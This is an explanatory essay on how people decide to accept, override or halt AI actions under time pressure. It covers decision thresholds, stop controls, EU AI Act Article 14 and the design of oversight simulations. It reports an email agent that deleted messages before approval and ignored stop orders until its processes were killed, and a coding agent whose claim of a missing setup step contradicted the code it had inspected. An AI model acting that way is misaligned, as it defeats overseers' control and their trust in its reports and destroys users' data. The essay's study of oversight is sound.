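# Human decisions to accept, override or halt AI systems under time pressure and scarcity

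## The overseer's task and what runs short

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity in which people appointed by an organisation monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, a set criterion or a legal provision calls for it. By this definition, oversight works to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. An overseer is a person with the authority to accept, change or stop what an AI system does.

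In the control room of a city's water network, for example, an AI system that runs the pumps might propose shutting a pumping station because a pressure reading has dropped. The overseer has twelve seconds to judge the proposal, and three more are waiting, with deadlines 20, 25 and 30 seconds from now. If a proper check takes ten seconds, she can finish at most three before the last deadline, so at least one proposal won't be properly checked. She could instead give each proposal seven and a half seconds, but then she would check all four badly. The decision window is the time between an AI's proposal and the moment when a decision no longer matters. Scarcity here means that care given to one case can't be given to another.

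### Accept, override, halt, or buy time

Accepting means letting the AI's action stand, so the station shuts. Overriding means replacing the action with one's own choice, such as running the station at half speed. Halting means stopping either the action, by cancelling this one command, or the whole system, by taking the AI off the pumps.

The overseer's fourth option is to buy time by putting the action on hold or taking a small step that is safe whether or not the AI is right. In the water network, she might open a reserve tank to keep the pressure up for a few minutes while someone checks the sensor.

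Which of these moves is possible depends largely on how fast a failure develops. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered this problem for chemical plants, reactors and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote that shutdown should be automatic where it is simple and inexpensive. A person can do it if the process can keep running for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A failure that develops within a few seconds, as in a pressurised-water reactor, needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. With somewhat slower failures, the operator can gain time by using responses practised until they need no thought. Bainbridge said this requires frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and enough knowledge of how the system fails to be sure that the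 practised responses cover every category of failure.

Twelve seconds does not fit neatly into that scheme, because it is probably enough time to recognise a familiar fault but too little to diagnose an unfamiliar one. Halting is not always safe either, since its safety depends on the state in which the system comes to rest. A crew cannot switch off an aircraft in the air, for example, and has to stabilise it instead.

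### Approving beforehand and watching

Oversight can mean two different jobs. In one, the AI prepares an action and waits for a person to approve it. In the other, the AI acts on its own while a person watches and steps in if necessary. Engineers often call the first "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop".

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an experiment with thirty people in a simulated control task, divided control work into four functions: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. These functions help distinguish prior approval from supervision of a running system. Under prior approval, the AI generates options and selects one, and the person decides whether it goes ahead. Under supervision of a running system, the AI also implements the option, and the person only monitors until something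 goes wrong.

An approver knows there is a case to decide because a request arrives, while a watcher has to notice it. An overseer's silence also has opposite effects in the two arrangements. If the overseer in the control room never gets to the fourth proposal, a system that waits for approval leaves the pumps as they are, and a system that acts unless stopped goes ahead. Either way, the designer who chose the default made the decision for her months earlier. Prior approval therefore looks safer, but it increases the number of decisions and brings approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as requests accumulate.

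### What can run short

Time is the obvious shortage. When the overseer has little of it, she can collect less evidence and falls back on what she already knew when the proposal arrived. Checking adds work even when it goes well. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

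Attention is a separate limit from time. Two people may have the same twelve seconds to decide, but if one of them is also flying an aircraft by hand, he has much less attention to give. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency, meaning slack monitoring of an automated system, arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. That suggests a busy overseer accepts too much. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation by Sinaiko that points the other way. Under light loads people let the computer assign most of the work, and under heavy loads they stepped in and overrode it much more often. The two findings may be compatible if a busy person neglects a system he trusts and takes control back from one he doubts. Workload alone is therefore a poor basis for predicting whether an overseer will accept too much or override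 too much.

Staff numbers determine how long the queue gets and whether a second opinion is available. An overseer with seconds to decide cannot add staff, but staffing is one of the few things a manager can change. Adding people does not automatically improve oversight, however. Gaube and colleagues examined the use of AI in hiring and found a risk that two formally appointed overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

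When information is short, extra time helps only if something useful will arrive in that time. If the pressure sensor is faulty and there is no second one, the overseer learns no more from looking at the reading for a minute than for a second. Gaube and colleagues separate three requirements: the relevant evidence must reach the overseer in time, she must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. A better display helps her notice evidence and training helps her interpret it, but neither can supply a measurement that nobody took. Some faults can't be seen in a single case. An AI that treats one group of applicants unfairly may make decisions that each look defensible, and the pattern appears only in weeks of aggregate data. The same framework therefore adds a slower layer of oversight, with its own staff, to supplement the people who judge cases in real time.

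Interventions can also run short. Suppose the water company allows two halts per shift because every restart strains the pipes. An overseer who uses one early has only one left for the rest of the shift, so she will reasonably want stronger grounds for an early halt than for a late one. Missing access rights, the effort and expense of stopping, and productivity targets that reward quick acceptance can also limit interventions, even without a written quota. Gaube and colleagues warn about the extreme case, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. This creates an illusion of control and is arguably worse than having no overseer, because other people become less vigilant.

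Relieving one shortage also makes up for another only partly. Doubling the staff shortens the queue, but the new people can do no more than the existing staff about a missing sensor or a locked stop control. Anyone who wants to improve a particular control room has to find out which shortage is limiting it before spending money.

### Ways of being wrong

A miss occurs when the overseer accepts a faulty action proposed by the AI, and a false alarm occurs when she blocks or replaces a sound one. These terms describe single cases, while over-reliance and under-reliance describe how a person behaves. An over-reliant person accepts the AI when it is wrong, and an under-reliant person rejects it when it is right. In their review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and traced failures of monitoring and biased decisions to it. They called the neglect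 of automation that would have helped "disuse".

Counts of false alarms and misses mean little separately, because an overseer can avoid every false alarm by never intervening and every miss by halting everything. Neither count includes cases where the overseer spots a real fault but replaces the faulty action with something worse.

Automation bias is narrower than over-reliance. It is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation against other available evidence. If the pressure reading is wrong and the overseer has nothing else to go on, accepting the shutdown is a mistake but not a sign of bias. If a second gauge on the same screen shows normal pressure and she accepts anyway, it is reasonable to suspect automation bias. The bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission).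 Good intentions offer limited protection. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would never respond to such an alert in that way.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's argument explains much of what makes this job hard. She observed that designers automate because they think people are unreliable, but then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and they amount to monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

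When an automated system fails, something unusual is usually going on, so the operator who takes over needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. But after months of only watching, the operator's skills have faded from disuse, and every clumsy correction adds to the work. The operator may not even be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own last action. Their knowledge of the plant suffers too, because people easily retrieve only what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result.

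He also lacks what human-factors researchers call situation awareness, a grasp of what the system is doing now, why, and where it is heading. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A person called in by an alarm has had no such preparation, so if he must act quickly, he does so with minimal information.

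Later experiments have confirmed this. In one, after an expert system that had been handling a navigation task failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions. The amount of control people had kept while the system was working made a major difference. The experimenters' best explanation was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people take in less when they only look at the results of someone else's decisions than when they have to make the decisions themselves. This is a problem for an overseer with a twelve-second window, because the time she needs to catch up reduces the time she has to decide.

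The operator's other duty is to monitor whether an automatic system does its job well, even though the company installed it because it does that job better than the operator. The operator cannot check each step in real time when the computer weighs more variables, faster and by more exact criteria, than a person can. Bainbridge concluded that the operator can only judge at a higher level whether the decisions look acceptable, and that if human judgment was inadequate for the original task, the operator's monitoring task is impossible. Automation can also hide a problem from the operator by compensating for it until it no longer can. In 1985, the autopilot of a China Airlines aircraft that had lost power in one engine corrected for the loss by lowering the left wing, which concealed the problem from the crew. When the crew disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and descended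 steeply.

Bainbridge's argument seems to apply fully to people who watch an automated system, and less certainly to people who approve its actions. She wrote about plants where intervention is rare, and acknowledged that operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of experience in controlling the process and thinking about it. Approving an AI's actions all day also keeps a person busy, but approving is different from doing, and it is doubtful how much of the underlying skill it maintains. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to intervene, may need the largest investment in training that person.

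### Where the task arises

People now oversee automated systems in many settings besides the control room. Programmers supervise coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, and approve or refuse individual commands. Much of this work is easy to undo, though a deleted database may not be. A drone operator may watch several aircraft, none of which can simply stop in mid-air. In identity checks, software matches a face against a list, and an officer decides whether to act on the match while the person is still standing there. In hospitals, AI tools mark suspected bleeding on head scans. Gaube and colleagues use this example to show how one person can hold two roles. The radiologist uses the tool to reach a diagnosis, and oversees it when she corrects its report. They doubt that real-time oversight will remain feasible everywhere, and say it may not be in systems made of many interacting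 AI agents.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* (European Commission, 2026) requires the provider, roughly the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, identify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both.

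As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation, so as to detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

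The article explicitly covers overriding and halting, and its reference to a safe state addresses cases like the aircraft that nobody can switch off. It also bars deployers of remote biometric identification systems from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Union or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can seriously harm someone.

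Article 14 sets no minimum time per decision, no limit on queue length and no detection rate that overseers must reach. A provider could supply a working stop button and an accurate manual, and the deployer could still give one person thirty seconds to review four proposals. Whether that counts as effective oversight depends on how one interprets the article's words "effectively", "appropriate" and "proportionate".

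These duties do not apply yet either. They were due for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up the national authorities. According to the National Law Review (2026), it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August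 2030 even if the design does not change.

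## Choosing to accept, override or halt

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override and halt an AI system, but it doesn't specify when they should. Under a simple rule from decision theory, the overseer chooses the option with the smallest expected loss. To calculate an option's expected loss, she multiplies the harm from each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

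### Comparing expected losses

The earlier proposal to shut the pumping station can be worked through with invented losses, where only the ratios matter. Accepting a faulty shutdown causes a loss of 50. If the overseer overrides the AI and runs the station at half speed instead, there is a one in ten chance of the same loss, so overriding has an expected loss of 5. Halting causes a loss of 1 whether or not the AI was right. She thinks there is a 6% chance that the proposal is faulty, so accepting it has an expected loss of 3. She should therefore halt, even though the AI is very probably right.

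Now suppose halting carries a loss of 10, as it might if the AI were flying an aircraft and halting meant diverting to the nearest airport. At 6% suspicion, she should accept. At 20% suspicion, accepting has an expected loss of 10, so she should override.

| Suspicion that the action is faulty | Accept | Override | Halt at a cost of 1 | Halt at a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
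| 20% | 10 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

Only the loss from accepting grows with suspicion, so the break-even point is the loss from the best alternative divided by the loss from a fault. When the loss from halting is low, this is 1/50, and the overseer should halt whenever her suspicion is above 2%. When the loss from halting is high, overriding is the best alternative, and the break-even point is 5/50, or 10%. She doesn't need a precise probability to use the rule, because once her suspicion is clearly above 10%, 20% and 40% lead to the same decision.

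In the aircraft version, halting is never the best choice, however suspicious she is, because her own substitute loses only 5. Halting can be the best choice if she has no substitute. *The Oversight Game* (2025) is a mathematical model of an AI that can either act or ask first, and of a human whose only remedy is shutdown. With the losses above, an overseer in that position should accept until her suspicion reaches 20%, while an overseer with a decent substitute should step in at 10%. The model also counts each request for approval as a loss to the human, whatever she answers, so asking is worthwhile only if her answers prevent more loss than the interruptions cause.

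An overseer's suspicion starts from how often the AI has been wrong in similar cases, and it should change with what the overseer sees. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a recorded session in which a coding agent tried to read a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing, but the code it had inspected contained that step. The failed read did little damage, but it was a reason to trust the agent's next claims less. A supervisor who saw it could take control, check those claims more closely, or let the agent carry on. Taking control would not remove the risk, because a person who works with an AI assistant still receives its suggestions and can act on a bad one.

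The simple rule assumes that the overseer's substitute fails 10% of the time in every case, but proposals that are hard for the AI may be hard for her too. If her substitutes fail 30% of the time when she is tempted to override, overriding has an expected loss of 15, and even the halt with the larger loss is better.

The rule also counts the full 50 for every fault she accepts, although an AI sometimes corrects its own mistakes. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) addressed this problem when testing AI models that supervise other AI agents. They restored a simulated shop's back office to the moment before an intervention and ran the agent on from there five times with the supervisor's replacement action and five times with the agent's original one. The supervisor earned credit only for the difference in success rates. It makes sense to score people's overrides the same way, since preventing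 a mistake the AI was about to correct has little benefit.

Expected loss is also the same for a 6% chance of losing 50 and a 0.006% chance of losing 50,000, so some designers add a second condition. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes an automatic gate for long-lived AI agents, which allows an action only if its expected loss is low enough and the probability of a serious loss is below a limit. Suppose a loss above 5 is serious and the limit is 5%. The gate would then block an action with a 6% chance of losing 50, even if abstaining meant losing 10. The plain rule would accept that action at an expected loss of 3, so the gate's extra caution adds 7 to the average loss. But the gate would allow the action with a 0.006% chance of losing 50,000, because that probability is far below the limit. Anyone worried mainly about rare catastrophes has to set a much stricter limit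 for them or assign them a larger loss.

### What a check is worth

A check has value only if its result could change the decision. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) applies this to doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient, withhold treatment or order a test first. It derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats above the upper one, and tests only in between. For an overseer, withholding treatment corresponds to accepting the AI's action, and treating corresponds to intervening.

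Suppose suspicion is 20% and halting causes a loss of 10. Without a check, the overseer should override, with an expected loss of 5. Now suppose she can use a check that catches 80% of faulty actions and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Out of 100 proposals, 20 are faulty and 80 are sound. The check flags 16 of the faulty ones and 8 of the sound ones, and she overrides these 24 at an expected loss of 5 each, or 120 in total. She accepts the other 76, including four faulty ones that cause a loss of 50 each, or 200 in total. The expected loss across all 100 is 320, or 3.2 per proposal. The check reduces the expected loss per proposal from 5 to 3.2, so it is worth up to 1.8.

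A hurried version of the check catches only half of the faults and still flags 10% of sound actions. It passes 82 of the 100 proposals, and 10 of those are faulty. A proposal that passes therefore has about a 12% chance of being faulty, which is above the break-even point of 10%. She should override whatever the check shows, so running it only wastes time. With this rate of false flags, a check must catch more than 60% of faults before a clean result justifies accepting.

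The better check is also worthwhile only when her suspicion is between about 1.4% and 33%. Below that range she should accept even if the check flags the action, and above it she should override even if it doesn't. The check is worth most, about 3.2, when her suspicion is at the 10% break-even point. If running the check takes 1 off its value, the range narrows to between about 4% and 26%.

These sums assume that a check either flags an action or passes it. Many checks instead give a graded result, from slightly to badly off, and the overseer can choose how bad it must look before she intervenes (her criterion). Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that doctors who treat a graded test as if its accuracy were fixed will test too rarely. The best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test, and the best cut-off for the hurried check likewise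 depends on the overseer's prior suspicion. If she treats even slightly odd readings as flags, the hurried check might catch 80% of faults while flagging 40% of sound actions. At 20% suspicion, the expected loss is then 4.4, and the check that seemed worthless is worth 0.6.

When time is scarce, a check must also save more than spending the same time on another proposal would. If checking the shutdown is worth 1.8 and an equally long check of another waiting proposal is worth 3, she should skip the shutdown check and override the shutdown. When checks differ in length, she can roughly compare what each saves per second. A four-second glance worth 1.2 is a better use of time than a ten-second inspection worth 1.8, provided she has something useful to do with the remaining six seconds.

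An exact solution takes more calculation, because the result of one check may determine whether a second is worth making. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* sets out the full method. At each point, it compares the loss from deciding now with the resources used by each check still within budget plus the loss expected after its result. It then repeats the comparison with the remaining budget. The paper uses this calculation as a standard for evaluation. Its working system uses a simpler method, and a person with twelve seconds to decide needs an even simpler one.

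### Waiting, and when to look

The overseer can check a command by waiting for more information, but harm may occur while she waits. Suppose that a second pressure reading will arrive in eight seconds, the decision window is twelve seconds, and cancelling the command takes two. She can wait for the reading and still have two seconds to decide. If the reading takes eleven seconds, it will arrive too late for her to cancel, so she should decide with the information she has. Opening the reserve tank lengthens the window, which may give her time to use the later reading.

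*Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviewed research on how people handle this trade-off. In one family of models, people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decide. A deadline may lower the threshold, which makes decisions faster but less accurate. Lowering it is sensible up to a point, because an overseer who demanded as much certainty for a twelve-second decision as for a ten-minute one would often run out of time before deciding.

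When an AI agent carries out a long task, the overseer must also choose how often to check its work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise AI agents that booked travel, processed invoices and played a cooking game. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, because one early mistake could spoil the later steps. When something was wrong, people tended to read the agent's steps from the beginning, find the error, correct it and have the agent redo the rest.

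The researchers built a model of this pattern that places checks to minimize the expected total time. Frequent checks waste time on steps that were fine, while rare ones mean redoing more work after a mistake. In a test with 48 participants, the model's checks cut task completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

That model measures losses only in time, however, which suits a spreadsheet that the agent can redo. If a step can't be undone, an overseer needs to check before it, even if the most efficient schedule would put the next check later. Canale and Soulis used such a rule for their AI supervisors, with a checkpoint before every refund, cancellation, email and stock adjustment, and before the agent declared the task finished. This produced 17 checkpoints per run on average, more than most people would want to examine carefully.

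### When halting does harm

Cancelling the shutdown of one pumping station leaves the water running as before, but if the overseer takes the AI off all the pumps, she must run them herself while three proposals wait, and the risks of halting then include her own errors. If a pipe really has burst, halting the AI does nothing about the leak. Stopping a coding agent halfway through moving a database may leave half the records in the old place and half in the new, which can be worse than letting it finish or never letting it start.

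The overseer should know how much harm or disruption halting would cause at each stage of a task. Halting often does the least harm just before an irreversible step begins, and once the step is under way it may be safer to let it finish. Designers can make halting less harmful by dividing long operations into stages that each end in a safe state, which may improve oversight more than a faster stop button would.

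Interventions can also spoil work that was going well. Canale and Soulis mixed runs that were going to succeed with runs that were going to fail, without telling the supervisors which were which. A supervisor who replaced an action in a good run lost points if the run then failed. Each intervention also deducted 5 points, on a scale where turning certain failure into certain success earns 100.

A quota on halts makes the choice harder. Suppose the overseer has one halt left for the shift, and halting carries a loss of 1. At 6% suspicion, halting would save 2 compared with accepting. But if there is a 30% chance of a worse case later in the shift, in which a halt would save 20, keeping the halt is worth 6 on average, so she should accept. At 20% suspicion she should override rather than halt, because halting would save only 4 more than overriding, which is still less than 6. Late in the shift,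 when the chance of a worse case has dropped below 10%, keeping the halt is worth less than 2, so she should use it at 6% suspicion, and on the last proposal she has no reason to keep it.

A manager can use the same calculation to judge the quota. If the quota makes overseers pass up many halts that would each have saved 2 or 4, the manager can add up those lost savings and weigh the total against the strain of restarting the pipes.

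The AI supervisors in *ReplayRCA* could intervene only once per run, so at each checkpoint they had to judge whether to save the intervention for a better use later. One of the best models at explaining failures afterwards was the weakest at preventing them live, with a gap of 14.5 points between its two scores on the same runs. Canale and Soulis tested AI models, and only five of them as live supervisors, so the result may not carry over to people. It is still a reason not to choose overseers only for how well they explain past failures.

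### A stop control has to work in time

A halt helps only if it takes effect before the damage is done. The decision window has to cover noticing the problem, judging it, reaching the control and waiting for the control to act. If a stop command takes five seconds to reach the pumps, the overseer has only seven of the twelve seconds to decide and act. An unreliable control also reduces the benefit of halting. Suppose halting carries a loss of 1 but takes effect soon enough in only half of cases. At 6% suspicion, its expected loss is then 1 plus half of 3, or 2.5, hardly better than the 3 from accepting.

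In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, described being unable to stop an AI agent quickly enough. She had been using OpenClaw, an agent that can manage a person's email and calendar. Tom's Hardware reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox, and told it not to act until she said so. It started deleting messages anyway, and she ordered it to stop twice, in different words. In Fortune, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her post: "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She had to run to her Mac mini, which was running the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* describes a screenshot in which she tells the agent that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on that computer.

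Yue judged the situation correctly, and nothing in her account suggests that she hesitated. But both of her safeguards worked only if the agent followed her instructions. Nothing outside the agent enforced the rule that it should wait for approval. She had first tried the arrangement on a small "toy" inbox. Ahmed reports that her full inbox was too large for the instructions that had worked in the trial, and that she called the episode a "rookie mistake". Krebs on Security (2026) describes her orders to stop as instant messages to a bot that was busy with something else. Killing the processes worked because it didn't require the agent to read or follow anything.

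The incident is one person's account, so it can't show how often such stops fail. But it suggests an easy test. Before relying on a stop control, an organisation can start a harmless task at full speed, have someone stop it from wherever the overseer will normally be, and count how many more actions the system takes before it halts. If an agent deletes ten emails a second and the only dependable control is a minute away, it will delete 600 emails before anyone can stop it.

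If people can't stop a system in time, the halt may have to be automatic. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a criterion for choosing between a person and an automatic device. It compares how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, weighting these errors by the losses they cause and by how often failures occur. Suppose 2% of actions are faulty and a miss causes a loss of 50. A rushed person misses 30% of the faults and needlessly halts 2% of sound actions, while an automatic device misses 5% and needlessly halts 15%. If a needless halt causes a loss of 1, the average loss per action is about 0.32 with the person and 0.20 with the device, so the device is better. If a needless halt causes a loss of 10, the averages are about 0.50 and 1.52, so the person is better. This fits Bainbridge's advice to automate shutdown where it is simple and inexpensive.

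### Recognising what to do

People don't do this arithmetic when they have twelve seconds to decide. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) studied how experts decide in about that time in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*. They interviewed 26 fire commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, about incidents that were unusual or hard to command. From the interviews they reconstructed 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. The commanders compared options at fewer than 12% of these points. At more than 80%, they recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what such situations call for, usually in less than a minute. In an account published by the USDA Forest Service, one of the researchers recalls that the commanders insisted they had never made any decisions.

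Klein and colleagues called this recognition-primed decision making. The commander matches the scene to a type he knows from experience, going by what he can see, what is causing it and what he wants to achieve. From the type, he knows what to expect next and recalls a short list of usual responses, with the most typical first. He considers the first response, often by picturing how it would go. If it seems workable, he acts. If it has a flaw, he tries to fix it or moves on to the next. He therefore always has something to do when time runs out, which he may not have if he is still comparing all the options.

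One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was hanging from the metal supports of a road sign beside a highway overpass. He rejected the standard harness and a rescue strap because both fasten from the front and she was face down. He could not think of another way to use the strap, and in less than a minute he had settled on a belt that firefighters use on ladders. The belt was too big and she slipped through it, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. He realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. The first option that seems workable may be much worse than one nobody thought of, and sometimes it fails.

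Recognition can also warn an expert that something is wrong. Another commander was spraying what looked like the source of a house fire when he noticed that the water had little effect and that the room was growing hotter and strangely quiet. He couldn't explain it, but he ordered his crew out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. An overseer might likewise treat behaviour that stops fitting any pattern she knows as a reason to hold a system's action, even before she can name the fault.

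The commanders also had to judge how long to inspect a fire before acting. At a factory fire, one stopped inspecting as soon as he saw flames coming through a wall, because he recognised a good place to aim the hoses. Another went down into a restaurant's basement to inspect a fire before calling for a hose crew, then lost time running back up to fetch them. An overseer faces the same decisions about checking and waiting, and the commanders made them without calculating.

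The study is weaker evidence that experts decide well in this way. It examined how the commanders decided but did not score whether they were right, and it found some errors of judgment. It relied on memory and had no formal measure of whether two people would classify the same decision alike. But Klein and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people trained in analytical methods decided better when they had enough time and showed no sign of benefiting when time was restricted.

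Recognition may work less well for an overseer than it did for the commanders. They drew the first option from their own experience, while an overseer usually gets it from the AI. If she only asks whether the proposal looks workable, she will probably accept any faulty one that looks plausible. When there is time, it should help to look at the gauges and form her own idea of what to do before she reads the proposal. Firefighters also get quick feedback, since smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds when the water is reaching the source of the fire. An overseer who rarely learns whether she was right to accept or halt has much less feedback from which to learn reliable patterns.

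Recognition suits an experienced overseer who has seconds to deal with a familiar fault. Calculation suits decisions that allow minutes or more, and unfamiliar problems that the overseer can safely put on hold. The commanders also deliberated more when a situation was unfamiliar. One fire at an oil pumping station burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had seen. The commanders there made more than half of their decisions by conscious deliberation, nearly always as a group.

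An unfamiliar fault that leaves only seconds to act is the hardest case, because the overseer has no pattern to recognise and no time to calculate. The organisation can calculate the break-even points for each type of action beforehand and turn them into instructions such as "if the two gauges disagree, hold the shutdown and open the reserve tank". Neerincx and colleagues recommend prepared routines, including rehearsed "plays" like those in a sports team's playbook, and advise teams to plan in advance when people can step in. A routine based on a visible sign can work even if the overseer doesn't understand the cause of the fault. If no such routine leads to a safe state, the system needs the automatic response that Bainbridge advised for the fastest failures.

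## Building a simulation of oversight under pressure

Decision windows, halt quotas and prepared instructions all depend on guesses about what overseers will do. Real incidents rarely test those guesses well, because they differ from one another in many ways at once. A simulation can give many people the same cases and change one condition at a time.

Suppose a relief agency plans to have people supervise an AI that allocates supplies after a flood. The agency wants to know how much worse supervisors do with 10 seconds per case than with 30, and with three halts than with unlimited halts. In the simulation, participants see the AI's proposed deliveries one at a time and accept, override or halt each one. Overriding means entering a different delivery, and halting means freezing the proposed one until a specialist can look at it. Combining the two time limits with the two halt allowances gives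 four conditions.

### A task with known right answers

Researchers can count misses only if they know which of the AI's actions were faulty, and in disaster relief they seldom know this for certain. INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, notes that early estimates of need are hard to produce from limited data. Even afterwards, it may be impossible to tell whether sending 400 blankets to one district was a mistake.

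Researchers can control a simulation more closely if they invent the task. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to prescribe medicines to sick aliens, each with its own rules linking symptoms to treatments. The rules determined the right answer, and the researchers could make easy and hard puzzles that looked alike. Real questions are closer to the job but harder to control. van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020), in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, used 16 clinical questions with expert-judged answers. Because some participants would already know some of the answers, everyone had to answer all 16 unaided before the main experiment.

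For the flood study, a program can generate each district's population, damage and stocks, then calculate which delivery would serve the most households. A proposal might count as faulty if it serves at least 20% fewer households than the best delivery, and as sound if it comes within 5%. The program discards proposals in between, which makes the scoring clear-cut but also removes the borderline cases that real overseers probably argue about most.

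The cases should also be separate, each with its own stocks. A continuous flood would be more realistic, but each participant's early choices would change the later cases, so participants would soon be judging different situations.

### How the AI fails

A real AI makes realistic mistakes, but researchers can't easily control when it makes them. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, trained two AI advisers for a naval battle game. They used well-trained versions in the medium and hard games and poorly trained versions in the easy ones, so the design can't separate the effects of adviser quality from those of game difficulty.

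A scripted AI avoids this problem. Swaroop and colleagues set theirs to recommend the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. They made its first two recommendations the best ones, because early errors can turn people against an AI for the rest of a session. Scripted errors may look arbitrary, however. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found a good compromise by running a real face-recognition system on their photographs and placing the simulated system's errors among the pairs that were hardest for the real one.

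In the flood study, 10% of the 60 cases are faulty. If the program made each case faulty with a 10% probability, about one participant in twenty would meet two faults or fewer, so it is better to give every participant exactly six faults in random positions. Two of the faults could contradict a figure on the screen, two could conflict with a district report that participants have to open, and two could leave out a district in need. Some of the sound cases should look odd, or participants will learn that oddness always means a fault.

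A halt in the simulation must also stop the delivery. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person is being notified and has no control.

### Creating time pressure

The strictest method is to remove the evidence after a set time. In the face-matching study, each pair of photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, and participants then answered without it. This controls how long people can look at the evidence but doesn't make them answer quickly. It suits judging a face seen briefly better than reviewing a delivery plan that stays on the screen.

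A response deadline limits the time for each decision, and the designer has to choose what happens when it passes. If the delivery goes ahead, each timeout on a faulty case counts as a miss, even if the participant was about to stop it. If the delivery waits, participants can halt it without penalty by letting the time run out. Swaroop and colleagues avoided this choice with a soft deadline. A 60-second countdown turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, then continued into negative numbers while participants could still answer. This design lost no answers, but participants could ignore the clock.

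A bonus for speed lets people decide for themselves how much care to give up for speed, as productivity targets do at work. The pressure then varies with how much each person wants the money, so researchers who rely on a bonus can't determine how much time overseers need to make a decision.

A queue of cases with one deadline for the whole block most closely resembles a control room where several proposals are waiting. Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, used this method, with two on-screen displays that helped people pace themselves. A shared deadline lets researchers see how people divide their time among cases. In an experiment by Gabaix and colleagues, cited in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, people with one time limit for a set of tasks spent longer on the harder ones. This skill is useful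 in an overseer, and a separate deadline for each case hides it. But because the slow decisions in a queue will mostly be the hard ones, comparing them with the quick decisions reveals little about the effect of hurrying.

Pressure can also come from the experimenter. In *Ubiquitous Working*, the experimenter told participants that another experiment needed the room, and an egg-timer ticked throughout. Participants couldn't see its display, and it never rang. This may resemble a rushed shift, but it gives participants no definite time limit.

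The agency's question is about windows of 10 and 30 seconds, so a hard deadline suits it best. If the planned system will act unless someone stops it, deliveries in the simulation should also go ahead when time runs out. The researchers should count timeouts separately from deliberate acceptances.

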